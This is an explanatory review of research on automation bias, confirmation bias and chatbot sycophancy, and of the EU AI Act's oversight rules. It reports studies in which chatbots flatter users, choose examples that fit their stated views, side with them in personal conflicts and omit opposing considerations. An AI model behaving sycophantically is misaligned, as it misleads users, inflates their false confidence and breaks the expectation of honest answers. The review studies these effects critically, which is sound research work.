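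Her trust in the program's answer for the essay in front of her should change much more. That answer is right 84 percent of the time when it agrees with hers, but only 50 percent of the time when it doesn't. This would be true even if she already knew that the program was 70 percent accurate. A large difference in trust could therefore be reasonable if Bashkirova and Krpan's participants were rating the recommendation for that one patient, but a single case justified only a small difference if they were rating the AI in general.

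The finding on expertise can also be explained without bias. If the teacher were right 90 percent of the time, one disagreement would lower the chance that the program is good to 26 percent instead of 40. People who really are more accurate should be more suspicious of an AI that contradicts them. But Bashkirova and Krpan's participants described their own expertise, and someone who overrates her expertise will reject too much good advice even if she reasons correctly from that belief.

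### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

The argument depends on the teacher and the program making independent errors. But both may be impressed by fluent writing, for example, and pass the same weak essays. The table shows how shared errors change the example. "Full overlap" means that the program and the teacher share as many mistakes as their accuracy allows. A good program then makes mistakes only on essays the teacher also gets wrong, while a bad program gets all of those essays wrong and others too.

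| Relation between the errors | Agreement with a good program | Agreement with a bad program | Chance it is good after agreement | Chance it is good after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 66% | 50% | 57% | 40% |
| Halfway to full overlap | 73% | 65% | 53% | 44% |
| Full overlap | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Full overlap for the bad program only | 66% | 80% | 45% | 63% |

With full overlap, the teacher agrees equally often with a good program and a bad one, so she can't use agreement to judge which she has. Agreement also gives her less reason to be confident about the essay, because an answer she and the program share is right 75 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent when their errors are independent.

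In the last row, agreement suggests that the program is the bad one. This could happen if the bad program had learned to imitate teachers with the same blind spot, while the good one had learned from a more reliable source. A teacher would then be wrong to trust the program more each time it agreed with her. A chatbot that adapts its answer to the user's opinion is worse still, since it would agree with her whatever she thought.

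*AI and XAI second opinion* describes false confirmation as exceedingly difficult to detect. When the teacher and the program make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to prompt a second look. She could estimate how often this happens only by checking a sample of the essays on which she and the program agreed.

### Dutch officials and stereotypes about teachers

A person's first opinion may come from a stereotype instead of the facts. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied this in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants received predictions of teachers' performance, along with other evidence that contradicted the predictions, and made decisions about the teachers' employment. Some read that an algorithm had made the predictions, and others read that a human expert had.

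The second and third experiments also varied the teachers' apparent ethnic background through their names. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people would follow a low prediction more readily for a teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than for one with a Dutch name. They use the term "selective adherence" for adopting advice when it fits a stereotype about a group.

| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the expert? | Selective adherence? |
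|---|---|---|---|
| First | 605 | No | Not tested |
| Second | 904 | No | Yes |
| Third | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In the second experiment, selective adherence did not differ significantly between the algorithm's advice and the expert's. People seem to have responded to what the advice said about the teacher, regardless of who gave it. For health advice, Dolan (2026) reports in *People trust human nurses more than AI* that people found human nurses more credible than AI, but that how intuitive the advice was often mattered more than its source.

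Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran the third experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal made civil servants more aware of discrimination. This is plausible, but civil servants may differ from other people in their training, or in how carefully they answer a survey about ethnicity. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without a similar group of civil servants tested before the scandal.

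Romeo and Conti cite these experiments, along with those on psychologists and police officers, as evidence that experts accept AI advice mainly when it fits their prior judgement. The third experiment doesn't support that claim, since the professionals in it showed no selective adherence.

The Dutch experiments' finding of no automation bias is also limited, because they compared an algorithm only with a human expert. They show that people did not give the algorithm special authority, but people who deferred too much to both sources would have produced the same result. How much they should have followed either source remains open. Skitka's experiment instead compared performance with and without an automated aid, and students made more errors with the aid when it failed.

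HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people did follow a biased AI. The 528 participants screened equally qualified applicants for 16 kinds of job, from computer systems analyst to housekeeper, and mirrored the racial bias in simulated AI recommendations even when it was moderate. These results are compatible with the Dutch ones because the applicants' qualifications gave the American participants little reason to reject the AI's preference, while the Dutch participants had evidence that contradicted the prediction.

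The argument that agreement is evidence of accuracy does little to justify selective adherence. It assumes that the person's first opinion is informative about the case, as the teacher's is when she has read the essay. A Moroccan-sounding name is not evidence of how well someone teaches, so a prediction is no more likely to be correct because it matches a stereotype about the name. If an algorithm has learned from past decisions influenced by the same stereotype, it will also share some errors with people who hold it.

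However, selective adherence is hard to distinguish from ordinary discrimination. Someone already inclined to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan-sounding name would appear to follow a low prediction for that teacher, even if the prediction did not influence the decision. A comparison with people who saw no prediction could show whether the advice made the discrimination worse.

### Loan decisions and shared gender bias

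In *It's only fair when I think it's fair*, Zipperling, Deck and colleagues (2025) looked at whether people prefer an AI that shares their gender bias. In the first experiment, participants decided whether each of ten people should get credit, saw an AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. The second experiment used the same procedure for predicting whether offenders would commit another crime. Some participants had an AI with a gender bias and others had one without. The researchers measured bias as the difference between acceptance rates for men and women, and compared the AI's bias with each participant's.

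Participants considered the AI fairer, and overrode fewer of its recommendations, the closer its bias was to their own. Explanations of which facts most influenced the AI's recommendations did not significantly change how fair it seemed. Zipperling and colleagues conclude that giving people a fair AI may not produce fair decisions, because people whose bias differs from the AI's will override it.

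Part of the result on overriding may be arithmetic. A participant who accepts men and women at the same rates as the AI is likely to agree with it about more of the applicants, so she has fewer recommendations to override. The researchers also assigned the AI's bias but not the participants'. Ten decisions give only a rough measure of a person's bias. If five of the applicants were women, changing one decision would move the women's acceptance rate by 20 percentage points.

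The ratings of fairness are harder to dismiss. Someone who treats men and women differently for no good reason isn't justified in calling an AI fair because it does the same. But she may believe that her decisions reflect the applicants' merits, and she would then see the AI's agreement as evidence that both are right.

### An AI that speaks to people about their symptoms

In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) measured how an AI's agreement changes people's confidence. In an online experiment, 81 people each read eight descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. An AI voice then recommended a diagnosis and gave a short reason, and they answered again. The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance. Each person heard four that agreed with their choice and four that disagreed, in random order.

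| Recommendation | Changed diagnosis | Average change in confidence | Estimated time to final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the first choice | 1.2% | +0.96 | 2.6 seconds |
| Disagreed with the first choice | 45.7% | −0.09 | 4.7 seconds |

The first column of results does not show confirmation bias. Participants gave up their own answer almost half the time, although nothing indicated that the AI was accurate. People who dismissed everything that contradicted them would have changed few diagnoses in either condition. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that deference to the AI alone could explain this column.

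They base their case for confirmation bias mainly on confidence ratings. They argue that someone equally sensitive to confirming and disconfirming evidence would lose about as much confidence after disagreement as she gained after agreement. But this standard is wrong when people can change their answer, because the second confidence rating may refer to a different diagnosis from the first.

If a person is right 60 percent of the time and an AI is right 75 percent of the time, with independent errors spread evenly over the two wrong diagnoses, they will agree in 50 of 100 cases and be right in 45 of those. She should therefore be 90 percent confident when they agree. In the 50 cases where they disagree, the AI will be right 30 times, she will be right 15 times and both will be wrong 5 times, so she should switch to the AI's diagnosis and be 60 percent confident in it. Her confidence rises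 by 30 percentage points after agreement and stays the same after disagreement, which resembles the pattern in the experiment even though she has no bias.

Decisions may also have taken longer simply because someone who has just heard a reason to prefer another diagnosis has more to think about than someone whose choice the AI has endorsed.

Participants who kept their diagnosis when the AI disagreed provide better evidence. Their confidence fell by only 0.36 points (176 trials), while those who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one (148 trials). People who keep their diagnosis rate the same one twice. If such a person's beliefs are consistent, the chance she gives to agreement multiplied by the resulting rise in confidence must equal the chance of disagreement multiplied by the resulting fall. Otherwise, she could expect to become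 more confident just by asking for advice.

Suppose that those who kept their diagnosis would have gained the average 0.96 points from agreement. Their fall of 0.36 after disagreement would be consistent with that gain only if they had expected the AI to agree with them about 27 percent of the time, which is less often than an AI picking one of the three diagnoses at random would agree. By this calculation, they gained too much confidence from agreement or lost too little from disagreement, as confirmation bias predicts.

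This conclusion is tentative. People who kept their diagnosis were probably surer of it than those who switched, or trusted the AI less, so they might have gained less than 0.96 points from agreement. Equal steps on the 1 to 7 scale also may not represent equal changes in probability. A stronger test would ask people for the probability of each diagnosis before and after the advice, which would show how their belief in their original diagnosis changed even when they switched.

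The human-like voice made no detectable difference. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues gave it audible breaths and hesitations, while the machine-like voice was flat and lower in pitch. Participants considered the human-like voice warmer and more trustworthy, but no more competent. The gap in confidence between agreement and disagreement was about one point with both voices (95 percent confidence interval for the difference between voices, −0.33 to 0.24). The estimate of the voice's effect on how often people changed their diagnosis was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. Participants rated both voices as fairly artificial, so a voice that could pass for a person's might have more influence.

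The sample was young and came mostly from the researchers' extended networks, and the cases were invented. The researchers did not score diagnoses as correct or incorrect, so the experiment can show how much the AI influenced people but not how often it led them into error.

Two experiments with human advisers, which Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite, give stronger reasons to suspect a bias. In one, by Kappes and colleagues, people could adjust a bet on their answer after seeing a partner's judgement. They took account of the strength of the partner's opinion only when it agreed with theirs. Treating agreement as evidence of accuracy cannot justify this, because a confident objection normally deserves more weight than a hesitant one.

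In the other, Yaniv and colleagues found that people became more confident when several opinions agreed, even when those opinions were redundant and the judgements were less accurate. The participants did not allow enough for the overlap between their sources. A patient who describes the same symptoms to two chatbots built on the same model could make this mistake by counting their matching answers as two independent opinions.

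## Chatbots that agree with the user

A chatbot can repeat the user's opinion because its answer depends on what the user types. If a teacher asks "What are the strengths of this essay?", she will get a list of strengths even if the essay is weak. If she adds that she is thinking of giving it 60 percent, the chatbot may find reasons for a 60, though it might have suggested 40 if she hadn't mentioned a grade. This tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy.

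### Questions that assume an answer

A one-sided question can mislead people even when the source of the answer does not tend to flatter them. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) examined this in 21 studies with 9,906 people. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, such as the health effects of caffeine and future gas prices. They then wrote the search term they would use to learn more, and a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis judged whether each term was one-sided.

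Between 9 and 34 percent of the search terms, depending on the topic, favoured one answer, and these tended to match what the person already believed, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was stronger (0.34) in another group, who searched for a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8 percent of that group said they had chosen their term to confirm their belief. Most of the others seem to have used the positive test strategy that Klayman and Ha described, looking for what they expected to find without meaning to protect their opinion.

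To test how one-sided searches affect beliefs, the researchers randomly assigned people to search Google for opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Afterward, the two groups' beliefs differed on all six topics, by amounts ranging from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. When the researchers showed people identical results under different caffeine search terms, their beliefs did not differ, so the wording of the term alone was not enough to cause the effect.

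The effect can extend to behaviour. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52 percent of those who had searched for caffeine's health benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36 percent of those who had searched for its risks.

An early version of ChatGPT had a similar influence, even though its answers to one-sided questions also mentioned the other side. People who read answers to opposite questions ended up about half a standard deviation apart in their views on gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy.

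These experiments gave everyone a one-sided question, although most people had written neutral ones. A study of 751 people gives a better idea of the effect in everyday use. Some searched with their own terms, and others had to use "caffeine health benefits and risks". A one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a difference afterwards of 0.64 points among people who used their own terms and 0.55 among those who used the balanced term. Narrow searching therefore helped old beliefs persist, but most of the persistence had some other cause. People may have read the balanced results selectively or had good reason to keep a belief after only one search.

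### Examples that fit the user's hypothesis

A search engine chooses among existing pages, while a chatbot can produce a new example to suit the view the user has revealed. Batista and Griffiths worked out how this would affect a user who reasons perfectly.

Suppose 100 teachers wonder whether writing a first draft by hand leads to better essays. Each thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it does. If handwriting helps, 75 percent of the classes that try it will improve, and if it doesn't, 25 percent will.

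1. Each teacher tells the chatbot which view she favours. Batista and Griffiths assume that people state a view as often as they believe it, so 60 teachers say that handwriting helps and 40 say that it doesn't.
2. The chatbot describes one class, chosen as if the teacher's view were true.
3. The teacher treats this class as independent evidence and updates her belief with Bayes' theorem.
4. The conversation continues, and the chatbot keeps choosing classes in the same way.

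| What the teacher said | Teachers | Heard about a class that improved | Heard about a class that didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting helps | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Handwriting doesn't help | 40 | 10 | 30 |

After one example, the 55 teachers who heard about a class that improved are 82 percent sure that handwriting helps (0.45/0.55). The 45 who heard about a class that didn't improve are 33 percent sure (0.15/0.45). The average over all 100 is still 60 percent.

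This is true in general. If p(h) is the belief in a hypothesis h before the conversation, p(d | h) is the chance of an example d if h is true, and p(d) is the overall chance of that example, then

average new belief in h = Σ (p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)) × p(d) = p(h)

where the sum covers all possible examples. The fraction is Bayes' theorem, and the p(d) after it is how often the chatbot gives example d. The two cancel because the chatbot's examples turn up exactly as often as users would expect real ones to.

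Individual teachers, however, become more confident in the view they stated. If seven of the first ten examples fit that view, a teacher who said that handwriting helps will be more than 99 percent sure that it does, and a teacher who said that it doesn't will put the chance that it helps below 2 percent. Eventually about 60 teachers are certain of one answer and 40 are certain of the other, whichever is true. If the chatbot had described real classes instead, all 100 would have approached the right answer.

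None of the teachers shows confirmation bias, since each gives the evidence the weight it would deserve if it were independent. Their only mistake is a false belief about how the chatbot chose its examples. They are like the person in the grading example who weighed an AI's prediction fairly but had heard the wrong accuracy figure. Training them to be more open-minded would not help, but telling them where the examples came from would, because examples chosen to fit their own view provide no evidence about handwriting.

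The exact result depends on the assumption in the first step. If all 100 teachers had stated the view they considered more likely, the chatbot would have given each of them an example chosen to show that handwriting helps. Their average belief that it helps would have risen to about 70 percent after one example, again whether or not handwriting really helps. A sycophantic chatbot could therefore strengthen a view that is already popular.

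*The echo chamber in your pocket*, a United Nations University article, describes a separate model with a similar conclusion. In that model, the chatbot's approval leads the user to propose a bolder version of the idea, which the chatbot also approves. As this repeats, even an ideally rational person can become falsely confident.

### A number game with GPT-5.1

Batista and Griffiths tested their argument with a version of Wason's 2-4-6 task in which a chatbot, rather than the participant, chose the new sequences. They asked 557 people, recruited online, to discover a rule. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but participants weren't told this. Everyone first saw 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule and rated how likely the guess was to be correct, from 0 to 100. The chatbot, GPT-5.1, then gave them a new sequence, and they guessed and rated again. After one more sequence, they made their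 final guess.

The experiment had five conditions, which differed in the chatbot's instructions. In the four with special instructions or a fixed list, every sequence was either meant to satisfy the rule or given without any instruction to mislead. The experiment was therefore about which examples people saw, unlike the diagnosis and puzzle experiments, which used false answers.

| Chatbot | What it gave someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" | Found the rule |
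|---|---|---|
| Random | Even numbers from a list prepared in advance | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | A sequence that broke the guess, such as 2, 8, 14 | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | A sequence of its own choice, with enthusiastic praise | 11.8% |
| Confirming | A sequence that fitted the guess, such as 8, 10, 12 | 8.4% |
| Default | A sequence of its own choice | 5.9% |

People given the random sequences found the rule five times as often as people with the default chatbot. Their confidence also fell by an average of 56.8 points between the first guess and the last. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot, but rose by 5.4 points with the default one and by 9.5 with the confirming one. Most people in every condition finished with a wrong guess, so losing confidence was usually the right response.

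The results support the prediction about confidence better than the one about discovery. The confirming and disconfirming chatbots had very different effects on users' confidence, but the difference between their users' discovery rates (8.4 and 14.1 percent) could easily be due to chance. Contradicting users' guesses made them doubt those guesses but did not reliably lead them to the right one.

This may be because the sequence 2, 8, 14 rules out "numbers that go up by two" but not "even numbers in increasing order", which the researchers also counted as wrong. Three different even numbers in random order are increasing one time in six, so random sequences would usually rule out any guess that requires an increase. An adviser that ignores the user's hypothesis can therefore be more useful than one that tries to contradict it.

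In the random condition, 16.1 percent of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent in the confirming condition. If the people who dropped out were the ones struggling, the random sequences would look more helpful than they were. But even if a sixth of the random group had dropped out and none of them would have found the rule, the group's discovery rate would still have been about 25 percent.

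Batista and Griffiths conclude that an ordinary chatbot behaves much like one told to confirm the user's guess. The two conditions had similar results, but the equivalence test allowed for a difference of up to 12 points in discovery rates, twice the ordinary chatbot's rate of 6 percent.

The default chatbot's sequences may also not have depended on the user's guess. A sequence like 8, 10, 12 is an obvious continuation of 2, 4, 6, whatever the user has said. Testing this would require another group whose default chatbot never saw their guesses.

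### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

A much larger experiment had almost the opposite result. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30. The tasks included dividing money between savings and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, and deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Almost all of the 30 tasks came from an earlier study, so the researchers could not pick ones that suited their hypothesis.

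For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning, such as towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". In about a third of the tasks, they then made their decision without a chat. In the others, they first talked for about three minutes with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The chatbot had either ordinary instructions or extra instructions to help people feel confident about their leaning. The opening message to the chatbot included the participant's leaning, unless the participant edited the message.

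Another language model checked the conversations against a list of considerations for and against each choice, and found that even the ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side. If the chatbot only reinforced people's existing views, those who leaned in opposite directions should have ended further apart than they did without a chatbot. The table gives the changes, in standard deviations, compared with no chat.

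| Measure | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Considerations that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the choices of opposite-leaning users | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap between their beliefs about which side the best choice was on | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Size of errors on tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty about the final choice, other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

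Without a chatbot, the choices of people with opposite leanings were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by about a fifth. Choices were estimated to move closer together in 25 of the 30 tasks, and only one task, which asked how much people would pay for coffee, showed even weak evidence of divergence. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap about as large as it was without any chat, so the added sycophancy worked against convergence but did not push people's choices apart on average.

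Extra time to think is unlikely to explain the convergence, because people who talked to the more sycophantic chatbot had just as long to reconsider and their choices did not move closer together.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mainly from economics, psychology and computer science, and 82 percent predicted the reverse, that a sycophantic chatbot would make people's choices diverge. The experts answered questions about sycophancy first, which may have encouraged that prediction.

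Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models, including leading ones available in September 2026. All of them supported the user's leaning more than they opposed it, but about three-quarters were less one-sided than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and none was as one-sided as its more sycophantic version. They found no trend towards greater sycophancy since 2024.

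### Why one chatbot misled people and the other helped

The two experiments differ most in how much the chatbot could add to what the user already knew. In Batista and Griffiths' argument, the examples depend entirely on the user's hypothesis. In the 30 tasks, 38 percent of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised went against the user's leaning, and the chatbot could also explain probabilities or work out a tax bill. Choices converged more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing considerations, though the researchers did not vary these features at random.

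A modest amount of outside information can overcome a chatbot's slant. In the earlier example, suppose handwriting doesn't help, and a teacher who thinks it does gets a mixture of real classes and classes chosen to fit her view. She will eventually reach the right answer if more than half of the classes are real, even if she treats them all as equally good evidence.

Conlon and Schwardmann propose that users also discount what a chatbot tells them because they expect it to be sycophantic. Suppose two teachers would give the same essay 70 and 50, and the chatbot's own estimate is 60. It shifts its answer 5 points toward each teacher's grade, so it suggests 65 to the first and 55 to the second. If both teachers expect a 5-point shift, each will work out that the chatbot's own estimate is 60. If they then average that estimate with their own grades, they will end up at 65 and 55, and the gap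 between them will fall from 20 points to 10.

Now suppose the chatbot shifts its answer by 15 points, suggesting 75 and 45, but the teachers still allow for a shift of only 5. They will take its estimates to be 70 and 50, the marks they already had in mind, so neither will change their mark. This is roughly what happened with the more sycophantic chatbot.

The results fit the model, but they do not show that people discounted the suggestions. Teachers who took the first pair of suggestions at face value would still finish closer together than they began, at 67.5 and 52.5. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others, perhaps because they had learned to expect flattery. But frequent users also found the conversations more useful, so they may just have given the chatbot more weight.

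The experiments also differed in that Batista and Griffiths asked people what they believed and how sure they were, while Conlon and Schwardmann focused on what people chose. When Conlon and Schwardmann looked at beliefs, they found some of the effect that Batista and Griffiths had predicted. The more sycophantic chatbot hardly changed the gap in choices, but it made people surer that the best choice lay on the side they had favoured. On tasks without a correct answer, it also made them more certain of their final choices than the ordinary chatbot did. A conversation can therefore leave a decision unchanged while making the person less likely to reconsider it.

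In all three studies that separated the content of the answers from their tone, content seems to have affected people's conclusions more. In the number game, people with the agreeable chatbot did no worse than people with the default one, despite the praise. In the 30 tasks, the share of supporting considerations predicted people's choices better than flattery did. The third study was about politics.

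### Political certainty and willingness to apologise

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people discuss four political topics with chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. Brief conversations with agreeing chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeing chatbots had the opposite effect. The one-sided selection of facts caused the change in attitudes, while validation explained people's enjoyment.

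Participants also considered the agreeing chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased. This suggests that users don't discount sycophancy, because people can't correct for a slant they don't notice. But Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models didn't affect attitudes in this study. Only chatbots instructed to agree or disagree did, and not always.

Personal conflicts differ from most of the 30 tasks because the chatbot usually gets only one side of the story. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

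They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those with a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those with a non-sycophantic one, an increase of 25 percent. They were also 10 percent less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants imagined themselves in conflicts the researchers had chosen. Their ratings of being in the right rose by 43 and 62 percent, and their willingness to make amends fell by 21 and 28 percent. Telling people that the reply came from a human rather than an AI made no significant difference.

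None of these experiments had a group that received no advice, so the sycophantic chatbot may have made people more self-righteous, the other chatbot may have made them more conciliatory, or both. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's members had judged the person to be wrong, so greater certainty of being right was probably a mistake. In the real conflicts, nobody established who was at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise.

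In an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the chatbot's sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which may explain how the chatbot influenced people. As in the number game, it could mislead people without stating anything false, by leaving out what did not fit their own view.

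Participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues warn that this gives companies a reason to keep their products sycophantic. In the 30-task experiment, however, people found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The two results are compatible if people like some agreement but not too much, since even the ordinary chatbot in that experiment sided with the user more than half the time.

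Most of these conversations lasted only minutes, but many people talk to the same chatbot for months. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. They report that sycophantic AI changed how users approached their closest relationships. Someone used to a chatbot that rarely disagrees may feel that talking to a friend who sometimes does takes more effort.

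## The EU rule on awareness of automation bias, and what reduces the bias

People who know how a chatbot chose its examples can discount those that only echo their own view. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law with stricter rules for riskier AI systems, relies on a similar idea. It tries to limit the harm from AI errors partly by making sure that the people who oversee a system know about automation bias.

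### What Article 14 requires

The Act gives duties to providers, which develop AI systems, and to deployers, which use them. If a company sells the marking program to a school, the company is the provider, the school is the deployer, and the teacher oversees the system.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, in its official text as of July 2026, covers "high-risk" systems. Some are regulated products or their safety components, which can include medical software. Others are used for listed purposes, including education, asylum and criminal proceedings.

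Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The provider must also enable the overseer to stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency people may have to rely on the output automatically or too much. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

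A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which include some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

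### When the duties apply

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes and a year later for products. Six days before the first date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for products.

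Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A company that first sells a marking program in November 2027 could keep selling the same version without ever complying with Article 14. But if the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect, but some of these older systems will have two more years.

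A more general duty to train staff already applies. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since July 2026, it has required them only to help staff develop that understanding, and they need not guarantee any particular level. A school can therefore comply by offering a course, even if its teachers learn little from it. A 20-hour course did not fully protect the physicians in Qazi's study from wrong advice.

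### Why awareness is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They found no explanation for this choice in the law's drafting history. Overseers may also show confirmation bias or algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. A provider that worries only about automation bias has an incentive to make overseers doubt the system, which may lead them to reject good advice.

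Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act gives the duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the parties that should have it. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, the training and the working conditions. For example, the school decides whether the teacher marks ten essays in an evening or forty. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, though Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read a duty to address it into the requirement for competence and training. The 2026 changes require the Commission to issue guidelines on both articles, which could settle the question.

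Awareness is a state of mind, so it is hard to prove that someone lacked it. A provider might claim to have met its duty by putting a notice in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and they suggest that automation bias itself could be evidence that the provider failed in this duty. But a court usually examines one decision or a few, and a person could accept a single error for many reasons. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on psychologists, who could review the working conditions or check time stamps for decisions made too quickly.

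People sometimes disagree about what the right decision was. In one of their examples, an AI selects three of ten women and four of ten men for job interviews. The women's selection rate is 75 percent of the men's, below the provider's fairness standard of 80 percent. One more woman would have made the rates equal, so the person overseeing the AI might reasonably judge the selection fair. If she accepts it, the provider's standard alone is not enough to show that she deferred to the AI.

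The duty may not apply to some systems, because a provider can conclude that a system on the list poses no significant risk. One possible reason is that the system is not meant to replace or influence, without proper human review, an assessment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can give such a system unintended influence. Agudo's experiments support this objection, since many participants abandoned a correct judgement of guilt after seeing the AI's rating.

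Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI. They chose the standards because they thought an amendment to the Act was unlikely. Parliament and the Council amended the Act a year later, but Article 14 still requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, not that anyone reduce it.

### What a good remedy would do

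A remedy should help people tell right advice from wrong. If it only makes them accept less of both, it may do more harm than good. Suppose the marking program gives pass-or-fail advice and is right 90 percent of the time. The teacher accepts 90 percent of its right advice and 60 percent of its wrong advice, so 85 percent of her decisions are correct.

| Effect of the remedy | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct if the program is right 90% of the time | Correct if it is right 50% of the time |
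|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 85% | 65% |
| She accepts less of everything | 70% | 40% | 69% | 65% |
| She rejects more wrong advice only | 90% | 40% | 87% | 75% |

If she is generally reluctant to follow advice, she loses 16 points with the better program and none with the worse one. A remedy that would do harm in ordinary use can therefore look harmless in an experiment where half of the advice is wrong.

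The same reasoning applies to the two-person rule for biometric matches. If each officer confirms 90 percent of true matches and 40 percent of false ones, and their errors are independent, both will confirm 81 percent of the true matches but only 16 percent of the false ones. But if the same faces fool both officers, the second check changes nothing. Skitka's pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone, although only one member of each pair pressed the buttons. Separate checks should work better, but both officers would still start from the same AI match.

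### Warning people that an AI can be wrong

Article 14 is based on the assumption that awareness changes behaviour. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this assumption in three experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. Participants looked at images of tissue made of dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had a fictitious disease, based on which colour was more common. For the first 60 images, a simulated AI displayed a recommendation above the image. The recommendation was wrong for ten images, all with the same 60 to 40 split between the colours. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

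The warning appeared once, before the first of the 60 images. In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong". Another read that 80 percent were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. In the other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, one group read a more general warning that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The comparison group read only that AI can help to reduce human error.

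The table gives the error rates for images with a 60 to 40 split, the hardest ones that had a right answer. When the AI was right, an error meant rejecting its advice. The last column gives the error rates after the AI was switched off, for the images it had got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.

| Experiment and group | AI wrong | AI right | Later, without AI |
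|---|---|---|---|
| First, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| First, "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| First, no information | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| Second, warned | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| Second, not warned | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| Third, warned | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| Third, not warned | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| Third, warned but never had AI | 4% | 13% | 6% |

(The last group saw no advice, so its first two figures are simply its error rates on the same images.)

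The warning roughly halved the errors in the first two experiments but made almost no difference in the third, which used the same message as the second. Vicente and Matute recommend telling people an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy, although the two groups given these figures did not differ reliably. The only reliable difference between groups was in the second half of the images with AI advice, where people who had read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than people given no information.

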